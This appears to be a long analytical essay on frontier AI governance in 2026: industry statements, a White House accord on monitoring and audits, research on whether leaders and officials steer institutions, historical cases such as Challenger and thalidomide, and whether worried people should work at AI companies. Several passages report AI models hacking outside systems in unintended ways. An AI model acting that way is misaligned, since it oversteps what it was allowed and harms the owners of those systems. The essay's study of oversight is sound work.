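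Huxiu also quoted critics who suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules because they were losing. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had just reached the top of the rankings. Fortune (2024) had described a similar worry that SB 1047 would lead to regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

This criticism is stronger for some rules than for others. Like the speed limit Amodei proposed, SB 53 applies mainly to the leading companies, so it hardly protects them from smaller rivals. A ban on releasing open-weight models would protect them much more. The June order is easier to criticise because the White House kept the details of its review private. Nolan (2026) reported critics' fear that Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". Even a fair process would raise that suspicion if smaller companies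 couldn't read the rules.

### What followed the July statement

The federal government did a good deal about AI in the months after *Pacing the Frontier*, but much of it had begun earlier. The administration finished its voluntary review framework in early August. The Center for American Progress traces that work to April, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos posed enormous cybersecurity risks. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, dates the government's more cautious approach to June. Both began before *Pacing the Frontier*, so the employees can't have caused either.

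By 6 August, Congress also had a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI. The bill appeared within nine days of the statement, so its sponsors had almost certainly started work on it earlier. Co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

In June, a month before it endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law. Government experts would have to evaluate each new model before release, but the government couldn't block the release, and the company could go ahead if the experts missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that such a requirement would constrain companies only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. If CAISI finished only four of ten evaluations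 on time, companies could release the other six models before it had reached a conclusion.

The clearest sign of the employees' influence is *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which five state lawmakers wrote on 3 September. The five, who included Bores and Wiener, had sponsored the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. They adopted the employees' phrase, writing that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, they asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with outsiders checking that they kept it. Some of the country's most sympathetic lawmakers were therefore asking the companies to arrange a slowdown themselves, five weeks after the employees had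 turned to government because companies couldn't slow down alone.

The employees had also asked for an international effort. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A hotline could help each government learn about an accident in the other country, but it would not provide the kind of tool the employees wanted, one that lets each government verify that the other has slowed down.

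Trump brought the companies together at the White House on 29 September. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

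- monitoring its models for dangerous capabilities and for unintended hacking, during training and in use;
- an internal team to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it creates no new legal requirements. It does not limit the pace of development. A company that broke the accord would face bad publicity, and perhaps Trump's anger, but no fine. Each company would find its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors and called the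 gap a giant loophole, although she runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

Under the accord, Ana's finding about the missing logs should reach an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, so a manager could no longer hide it so easily in a launch summary. But nobody outside the company could make it delay the launch. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The warnings had reached executives, so another internal team might not have helped unless it had the authority to overrule those executives.

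The accord's text suggests that the hacking incidents did more to bring it about than the employees' statement did. The accord specifically requires companies to stop their models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed such incidents. The employees' one request isn't in the text. Their statement may still have helped by making it normal for chief executives to discuss the danger in public, as Amodei and Sam Altman did that month. But the accord would probably have looked much the same without the statement.

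Zuckerberg, who had criticised the talk of doom in July, told reporters that the accord was something "the whole industry could come to", as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). An agreement that had to satisfy both him and Amodei was unlikely to limit the pace of AI development. But it covered Meta and xAI, which might not have joined a stricter one.

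Both Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord a start, and its text says that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law "over time". Roughly this happened in California, where SB 53 followed voluntary safety policies. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility, and that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A voluntary agreement can prepare the way for a law or give politicians an excuse not to pass one. In November, Amodei was still asking for legislation that would set speed limits and require outside audits.

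## How much do individuals steer large institutions in other fields?

The oldest frontier AI company dates from 2010, and we can't observe how it would have developed under different leaders. Economists can better estimate how much individual presidents, chief executives and officials matter, because there are thousands of them to study. Historians have also examined several institutions whose own experts warned of danger.

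### National leaders

Countries don't change leaders at random, so it's hard to tell what difference a leader makes. If growth picks up under a new president, the president may deserve the credit, or voters may have dismissed the old one just before a recession was going to end anyway. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy.

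In "Do Leaders Matter?" (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries since 1945, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, because a bad economy might provoke an assassin, and had enough data on 57 of the other deaths. For each one, they compared economic growth in the five years before and after the death, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country. They counted changes in either direction, because a death can remove a bad leader or a good one. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after he died.

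Growth changed more after the 57 deaths than chance would explain. The estimates imply that a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, or better than about 84% of leaders, adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. After ten years, the economy would be about 16% larger than under an average leader. Among autocrats the effect was 2.1 points, and it was strongest where no political party or legislature could constrain the leader. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies.

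That last result has two possible explanations. Courts, legislatures and parties may stop a democratic leader from doing much. Or elections may produce leaders so alike that replacing one with another changes little, even though a very different person would have changed a lot.

*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) points out that a leader's sudden death can also disrupt a country, so growth might change even if all leaders were equally good. Jones and Olken had allowed for this by ignoring the year of the death and, in some tests, the next year or two, and their results mostly held. Berry and Fowler used a method that doesn't rely on deaths. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders served and checked how well the shuffled terms matched the ups and downs of the economy. If leaders made no difference, the real terms should match no better than the shuffled ones.

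Mayors can seem to affect employment even when they are matched to the wrong years. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the order of mayors in large American cities, the mayors' identities still seemed to explain 60.6% of the variation in employment, compared with 60.8% in the true order. Employment tends to rise or fall for several years at a time, so a mayor who happens to serve during a boom looks like its cause.

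The true order of national leaders matched growth better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffles, and the estimated effect was again about 1.5 points a year. The table gives some of Berry and Fowler's other estimates.

| Leaders | Outcome | Estimated share of variation due to leaders | Chance of a result this strong if leaders made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Economic growth | 24% | 0.3% |
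| US governors | Property crime | 18% | 3.8% |
| US governors | Income | 16% | 24% |
| US mayors | Employment | 7% | 43% |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 0% | 41% |
| American football coaches (NFL) | Games won | 21% | 1.5% |

Berry and Fowler found that governors clearly affected their states' revenue and property crime, but found little evidence that they affected income or jobs. This makes sense, because a governor can change a budget much more easily than a whole economy. Similarly, the head of an AI company has much more control over how much testing the company does than over when somebody builds AGI.

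It is also much easier to show that leaders matter in general than to show which ones did. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual national leaders' contributions to growth and could distinguish few of them from chance. According to Berry and Fowler, Easterly and Pennings also dispute the claim that leaders matter less in democracies. But Berry and Fowler's own test found little sign that leaders have an effect in democracies.

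### Chief executives

The evidence on companies is more mixed. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed just over 500 senior managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American firms. If a manager's second firm came to behave like the first, the manager's style might be the reason. Accounting for who the managers were explained, on average, over four percentage points more of the variation in firms' decisions and performance. For the number of other companies a firm bought, the share explained rose from 25% to 36%.

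But firms choose their managers. A board that has decided to buy up competitors will probably hire someone who has done so before, so the board is at least as responsible as the manager for the purchases that follow. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged this and said they were not trying to estimate a causal effect.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore looked at chief executives' departures that had nothing to do with the board's plans. An early version of their study used deaths, health problems and some ordinary retirements in a group of 8,615 firms, according to *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011). Firms' policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but changed a lot after others, especially when the board had many candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues concluded that a chief executive's style probably affects a firm, but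 that the board foresees the effect when it makes the appointment. They also found that managers did not carry a style from one employer to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

Berry and Fowler's shuffling test found even less evidence that chief executives influence their firms. Of nine outcomes at nearly 600 large American firms, only the amount of cash a firm held showed a statistically significant effect. With nine separate tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. However, some of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out large effects, and boards that choose well might appoint people who are about equally good, which would make chief executives' influence hard to detect.

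Other research finds that chief executives matter a great deal. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, the firm's operating profitability fell by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. The fall was about half as large when another senior manager was ill. Firms had not been doing worse before their chief executives fell ill, and the result held for illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress. The firms were small and medium-sized (INSEAD, 2020), so one person's absence probably mattered more than it would at Google.

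The Danish study compares firms whose boss is present with firms whose boss is away, while Fee and colleagues compare one boss with the next. A company may badly need somebody in charge and yet behave much the same whoever it is. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Jenter, Matveyev and Roth also compared bosses with their successors in *Good and Bad CEOs* (2024) and found that individuals mattered. They concluded from share price movements when chief executives died that many had been reducing the value of their firms. These price movements also predicted changes in the firms' performance. A later version (2026) covers 449 deaths, of which 152 were sudden.

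All of these studies concern ordinary business decisions and results. A safety-minded chief executive has the harder task of making a company give up some profit for a goal its investors may not share. Fee and colleagues' findings suggest that this is most likely to happen when the people who appoint the chief executive also want it.

### Officials below the top

People in much less senior posts can also make a large difference to how well an institution works. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. These bodies often paid very different prices for the same goods. Best and colleagues examined how much of the difference came from the officials who ran the purchases and how much from the hospitals, schools and ministries they were buying for.

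Suppose a hospital pays 120 roubles for a box of gloves and a school pays 100. The hospital's purchasing officer may be bad at the job, or suppliers may charge the hospital more because it makes awkward demands. As long as each officer always buys for the same place, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Then the two officers swap jobs, and both the hospital and the school pay 110. The hospital's price fell by 10 roubles, so the change of officer accounts for half of the original 20-rouble gap. The other half is due to the hospital itself, whoever does the buying.

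Russian officials changed posts often, and some bought for several organisations, so Best and colleagues could study about 65,000 cases in which an organisation switched from one official to another. They attributed 39% of the variation in prices to officials and organisations together, in roughly equal shares. Their 2018 draft put the total at 60%, so the figure depends a good deal on the method. The switches are more direct evidence. When an organisation replaced an official from the worst quarter with one from the best quarter, its prices fell by 18% on average. The drop came at the time of the switch, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

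As far as Best and colleagues knew, all the officials earned a flat salary, so bonuses can't explain why some did so much better than others. But the officials' only task, within the rules, was to pay the lowest possible price, so the good ones were doing what the institution wanted, whereas Ana wants something her company doesn't. The Russian study is a reason to care who does the testing at an AI company or a regulator. It is much weaker evidence that someone in that job can change the institution's goals.

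### Good people in a hurry

The same Russian official might pay a different price after moving to another organisation. In a 1973 experiment, a much smaller change in circumstances seemed to affect whether people helped a stranger.

The psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to walk to another building and record a short talk. Half were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. The researchers told some students that they had time to spare, others that they should go straight over, and others that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning, who was working for the researchers. Several of the students who were going to talk about the parable stepped over him. Of the students with time to spare,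 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those told they were late.

The experiment was very small, though textbooks often cite it as proof that circumstances matter more than character. The 63% was five students out of eight, and the 10% was one out of ten. If two more of the late students had stopped, their figure would have been 30%. Darley and Batson reported that the topic of the talk made no significant difference, though 10 of the 19 students with the parable helped, compared with 6 of the 21 with another topic. Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data in 1975 and argued that they favoured the view that the parable increased helping. So what the students were thinking about may have mattered as well as how late they were. All the students were training for the ministry, so the experiment couldn't show how they compared with less well-intentioned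 people.

The late students weren't necessarily callous. Somebody was waiting for them, and Darley and Batson suggested that they felt torn between two people who needed their help. Ana's colleagues may feel the same way in the week before a release, when customers and other teams are depending on them. If so, giving people more time to decide could do some good, even without hiring better people. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models might help a little for this reason.

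### The physicists and the bomb

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade the American government to take atomic weapons seriously, because he feared Germany would build them first. Altman gave much the same reason for founding OpenAI. By late 1944 the evidence showed that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory. He was apparently the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds before it finished the bomb.

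Rotblat explained in a 1985 essay why others had stayed. Some colleagues who shared his doubts were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. After security officers accused him of being a spy, Rotblat agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his resignation couldn't make his doubts common knowledge. The project continued without him.

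Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected more openly in 1945. In June a committee of seven, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A panel of four senior scientists, including the Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, considered the idea and said it could see no acceptable alternative to military use. In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the terms of surrender and refused them. The petition went through General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and reached the Secretary of War's office only on 1 August, when Truman was abroad. Truman apparently did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

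Even prompt delivery might not have changed his mind, because the scientists disagreed among themselves. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of them that July, 46% chose the most popular answer, a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. That phrase could mean a harmless show of force or the destruction of a city.

The objections also came very late. The project had depended on its scientists for years, but by the summer of 1945 the bomb was nearly ready and the Chicago laboratory had done most of its share. Few scientists would have refused to work while they still believed they were racing Germany. The physicists had more success after the war, when they helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy. In 1946 Congress instead passed a law that gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

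In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. All eight who attended, including the chair, Robert Oppenheimer, were against it. Six thought the country should promise never to build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to ask the Soviet Union to make the same promise. The commissioners opposed the bomb by three to two. In January 1950, Truman ordered work on it to continue, at the end of a meeting of about seven minutes in which he asked whether the Soviet Union could build one too.

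These advisers had almost every advantage a safety-minded insider at an AI company could hope for. They were eminent and well informed, the government had asked for their opinion, and they agreed on what to do. But they had no authority to make the decision, and the person who did was afraid of a rival.

It is still uncertain whether their advice would have made the world safer. Herbert York, who later ran a nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in a 1976 book that the United States could have waited without much danger because it already had a large stock of atomic bombs. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity and gone ahead anyway. If Sakharov was right, the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, and goodwill on one side would not have ended the race.

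The advisers had also argued that the design might never work. That argument no longer held after 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better design. Oppenheimer later said the new design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against pursuing it. A safety-minded researcher who opposes a model because it is unreliable may also lose that argument once somebody makes the model reliable. In 1954 the commission stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance, after charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which gave later advisers a reason to be careful about dissenting.

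### How risk became normal at NASA

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings stopped hot gas from leaking through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal them. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could kill the crew. Thiokol recommended not launching below 12°C (53°F), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight.

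NASA managers objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his boss in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

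McDonald seemed able to stop the launch by withholding his signature, but somebody else could sign instead. The engineers' evidence was also less persuasive than it could have been. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which included a warm flight as well as the coldest one. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights and found seal damage on all four at 17°C (63°F) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers later said that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof by asking them to show that the launch was unsafe.

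The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to satisfy a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the records for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, thought the problem had started much earlier. Engineers first found a damaged seal after a flight in 1981. Whenever damage recurred, they studied it, decided it was within a safe margin and flew again, and eventually they came to expect it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts something it would once have treated as a warning.

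In Vaughan's account, nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The managers weighed one evening's alarm against years of analysis that had found the seals acceptable, some of it by the same engineers who were now raising the alarm. Her explanation is compatible with the commission's, since a little pressure may have been enough once everyone had grown used to the damage. But the remedies differ. Shielding managers from a customer's anger would not have corrected the earlier analyses, which conscientious people had written with plenty of time to think.

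Something similar could happen at Ana's company. If it releases a model with unexplained gaps in its logs and nothing goes wrong, gaps in the next model's logs will look less alarming. After five such releases, Ana herself may write "known issue, no harm observed" in her report, with good intentions and without saying anything false.

### How Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market

In September 1960 the drug company William S. Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. American law let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor, so she declared the application incomplete. Merrell then had to submit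 more evidence, and the 60 days began again.

She did this repeatedly for over a year. Merrell contacted her and her superiors about 50 times and complained that she was being unreasonable, but her superiors supported her. Early in 1961 she read a report that the drug might damage patients' nerves and asked the company to show that the drug was also safe in pregnancy. That November doctors abroad linked thalidomide to babies born with severely malformed limbs. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but fewer than 20 in the United States, where Merrell had handed out samples to doctors while it waited for approval.

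Kelsey was no more conscientious than Boisjoly and had less proof, but she had the authority to withhold approval. The burden was on Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe, so the drug stayed off the American market for as long as she remained unconvinced. Her salary also didn't depend on Merrell's sales, whereas Boisjoly's employer, Thiokol, depended on NASA for its contract.

A less careful reviewer with the same power might have let the 60 days run out. So Kelsey's case supports the claim that good people help when they hold the right powers, and it also shows that the powers need good people to use them. Such powers can also keep useful drugs from people who need them. Congress made drug approval stricter in 1962, partly because of thalidomide, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients. This harm gets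 less notice because people rarely find out about a blocked product that would have helped them, while an official who blocks a dangerous one may become famous.

### What carries over to AI companies

The research on national leaders suggests that who is in charge matters most when few other people can stop them. Bennedsen and colleagues likewise found large effects in family firms and in firms without a board. Some frontier AI companies are more like these firms than like a typical listed company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Anthropic's founders can together outvote its other shareholders. Their beliefs about AI risk probably matter more than the average study of chief executives would suggest. But they are less free than an autocrat, because an AI company's customers and researchers can go to a rival within weeks, while an autocrat's citizens can't easily move to another country.

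The statistical methods carry over less well. Researchers can measure growth, profits and prices every year, but an AI catastrophe would be rare and might happen only once. A leader who cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5% would have achieved something enormous, but in 19 cases out of 20 the outcome would be the same as without that reduction. A test like Berry and Fowler's might therefore fail to detect even a very influential leader's effect.

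AI researchers are in a stronger position than the physicists of 1945. They can sign public letters and talk to each other across companies, and their employers need them to build the next model, whereas the army needed few of the Chicago scientists once the bomb was ready. Employers may not need the researchers for long, since AI already writes most of the companies' code. If the companies succeed in automating AI research, a researcher's refusal to work will hinder them much less. Researchers who would refuse under some circumstances therefore have a reason to decide early what those circumstances are.

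Nobody in AI yet has a position like Kelsey's. CAISI, the federal institute that tests models, can't block a release. The federal law that OpenAI proposed in June would have given reviewers a deadline like Kelsey's, but no power to restart the clock or refuse approval. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, but the foundation owns 26% of the company, so it has a financial stake in the products it would be holding back.

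An AI regulator with all of Kelsey's powers would still have a harder job. Her delay worked because thalidomide was already on sale in other countries, where doctors discovered the harm while she waited. If a regulator delayed a new frontier model, there might be no earlier users to learn from. The regulator would then have to find the danger by testing, and Anthropic's tests have often been inconclusive.

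## Should a concerned person join, stay or leave?

No regulator can yet keep a dangerous model off the market as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, so some people who fear AI look for work at the companies that build it. Others with the same fear think this makes things worse. In a hypothetical case, Ana's company offers her friend Clara a job on its testing team. Clara thinks the company's models might one day kill a great many people.

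### The case for working inside

Shlegeris's argument for having ten worried people at a careless company depends on their asking little of it. In *Ten people on the inside*, he imagines a company that works like a startup, where staff can do much of what they like as long as nobody objects. The ten would have few allies and perhaps 3% of the computing power, so they would stick to precautions that need few resources and don't slow their colleagues down. The company would then find it easier "to let them do their thing than to fire them".

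Several replies to the essay doubted that this would work. One commenter, who had Google's experience in mind, thought there were "approximately zero useful things" the ten could do without making anyone else's work harder. The commenter expected them to get about 0.3% of the computing power, though even that could support useful work. Another reply conceded that at least some of the ten would need political savvy that is unusual among safety researchers. Others suggested that the company might stop hiring worried people once they became a nuisance, or give its most dangerous project to a small trusted group. Shlegeris's argument is therefore stronger if the ten are good at getting things done in a company as well as worried.

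Working from inside also helps more at some companies than others. A reply in the same thread advised safety staff against leaving a company that has very few of them, but said this didn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would adopt reasonable precautions anyway. So a worried person may do the most good at the company where they would least like to work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) acknowledged that too much of the field's talent may be gathering at Anthropic and that he was adding to it.

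80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that some jobs in safety, security and governance may be among the most useful anywhere, even at a company that does harm overall. But it thinks most other jobs mainly speed up dangerous AI, and it advises readers to avoid them unless they have great trust in the company's leaders. It became more wary when it revised the advice in 2024, after a year that included the turmoil at OpenAI. Even for people it encourages to join, it says that influencing the company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason", and its case for joining rests mostly on the safety work itself. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

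*Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's early 2025 essay for Brookings, makes a more hopeful case for steering. It argues that AI companies can't easily replace their best researchers. An experienced technologist had once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and some of them earned $5 million a year or more. But the essay acknowledges that no employee may be able to stop a release alone, that executives control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign. Clara isn't one of the hundred, so she would have much less leverage.

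Clara may also have little time to use her influence, since automated AI research would make her easier to replace. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely says he thinks researchers can affect whether their bosses sign a military contract, but he doesn't expect researchers to stop them from automating AI research. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* warns people at frontier AI companies that their influence "may disappear soon". If it does, Clara shouldn't plan to spend five years earning promotions before raising her first objection.

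### The case against

Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that Clara could do harm even if her research were good. A company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Ellen calls this safety-washing. Suppose a brilliant engineer leaves a university to join the company because Clara is on its testing team. The engineer may then speed up the development of the company's models enough to outweigh Clara's improvements to their safety.

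One commenter replied that if Clara turned the job down, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety would take it, and the company would continue its safety-washing, "just marginally less effectively". The commenter added that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a persuasive person who keeps warning of disaster can shift them. Such a person might do more good as an ordinary engineer, because colleagues expect a safety researcher to worry.

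Ellen argues that Clara shouldn't treat this as a decision for one person. If career advisers and the whole AI safety community stopped endorsing these jobs, the public would learn that the people who understood the danger best refused to work for the companies. Ellen would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" working there. This could work if nearly everyone refused, but it is another collective action problem. If Clara refuses and others don't, the company keeps its good reputation and gets a worse tester. Benjamin Hilton, replying for 80,000 Hours, said that it disagreed and that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some readers.

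Some people tell engineers never to work at a frontier AI company, because they expect the pressure to build more capable models to change what employees believe as well as what they do. Richard Ngo's account of the excuses he made at OpenAI supports this expectation. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* suspected that almost everyone expects to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them. They can't all be right, because any influence one colleague has is influence another receives.

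Suppose Clara puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and joins a team of nine people who put it at 2%. The average of the ten estimates is 3.8%. If everyone's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards that average each year, then after five years Clara's has fallen to 13.4%, while each colleague's has risen only to 2.7%. Her estimate has moved nine times as far as any of theirs, even though everyone adjusts at the same rate.

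Clara's colleagues might be right, in which case she would be learning something. Carlsmith refused to promise in advance that Anthropic would never change his mind, because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. But he had published his main views on AI before he joined, so he and others can check how much those views change. 80,000 Hours advises people like Clara to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success.

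People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about whether to work at an AI company. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic, accepts much of what the critics believe about the danger. He thinks that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that nobody has an adequate plan for preventing it. He joined because he thought that Anthropic could do useful things that outsiders couldn't, and that his own work might do good even if the company did not.

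### What the two sides disagree about

A simple expression shows where they differ. The value of joining is

V = pD − H

where p is the chance that Clara changes a decision that her replacement would not have changed, D is how much the change reduces the risk of catastrophe, and H is how much her work adds to that risk, again compared with her replacement's. In the table, the invented values of D, H and V are in millionths, so 1,000 means a tenth of a percentage point.

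| | Someone who favours joining | Someone who opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | 5% | 1% |
| **D** | 1,000 | 500 |
| **H** | 10 | 20 |
| **V** | 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = +40 | 0.01 × 500 − 20 = −15 |

If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million change in its probability changes the expected number of deaths by 8,000. The supporter thinks Clara would save 320,000 lives on average by joining, while the opponent thinks she would cause 120,000 deaths on average. The size of these numbers may be why the argument gets so heated, even though both believe she would most likely change nothing.

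The most important input is p. If the supporter accepted only the opponent's figure for p, V would fall from +40 to zero. Accepting only the opponent's D would leave V at +15, and accepting only the opponent's H would leave it at +30. Shlegeris and the commenters who doubted him were mostly arguing about p, since they disagreed about how much ten people could get done. Ellen's point about safety-washing concerns H. So does the objection that research on making models obey people also makes them easier to sell, which gives everyone else less time to find better methods.

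Both p and H depend on who would take the job instead. If Clara's replacement would be exactly like her, both are zero and it doesn't matter whether she takes the job. The case for joining is strongest when the replacement would be just as skilled but less worried, because Clara would then add little to the company's speed and might make different decisions. The case is weakest when the replacement would be just as worried but less skilled.

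80,000 Hours finds weak the argument that a harmful job does no extra harm because somebody else would do it anyway. The company presumably hired someone because it expected them to do the job better than the next candidate, and its high salaries suggest that it can't find enough good people. 80,000 Hours adds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work even if somebody else would. One anonymous adviser it quotes was less worried. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, the adviser noted, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the total. But the benefit of one more safety researcher may be just as small. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher who had accepted a job on a safety team wrote that far more people want these jobs than can get them, so the next candidate may be nearly as good.

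Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and Clara has a reason to overestimate p if she wants the job. She also has to consider her alternatives. If she could reduce the risk by 60 millionths at an outside group that tests models, she should turn down a job where she would reduce it by 40 millionths. Carlsmith said much of his own uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere.

### Bargaining before accepting an offer

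Clara may be able to change the company a little before she joins. Once it has made her an offer, it wants her to say yes, and she has no salary or shares there to lose by saying no. She could ask for a written policy that protects whistleblowers, or for a public commitment to staff the safety team properly. If she turns the job down, she can tell the recruiter what was missing. Dario Amodei's "race to the top" is supposed to work through this kind of pressure.

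The evidence that candidates can win concessions by negotiating before they join is mostly anecdotal, but Carlsmith won one for himself. Anthropic agreed before he joined that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI risk, as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. Anthropic probably gave up very little by agreeing to this. Clara would find it harder to win a change that affected the whole company, unless many other candidates asked for the same thing.

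A concerned person would probably have more bargaining power at a company that is struggling to keep its staff. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) gives figures from Zeki, which tracks researchers and advanced engineers. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in spring 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three. These ratios partly reflect how fast each company wants to grow, but DeepMind probably has more reason than Anthropic to listen to a candidate who might turn down an offer.

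### The threat to leave

Once Clara joins, she has to decide whether to stay, just as Ana does. Hirschman's theory of voice and exit began with the question of why Nigeria's railways didn't improve in the 1960s, when they were losing freight to trucks even on long routes that should have suited trains. He argued that the customers who would have complained most had switched to trucks. Their departure didn't hurt the managers, because the government covered the losses.

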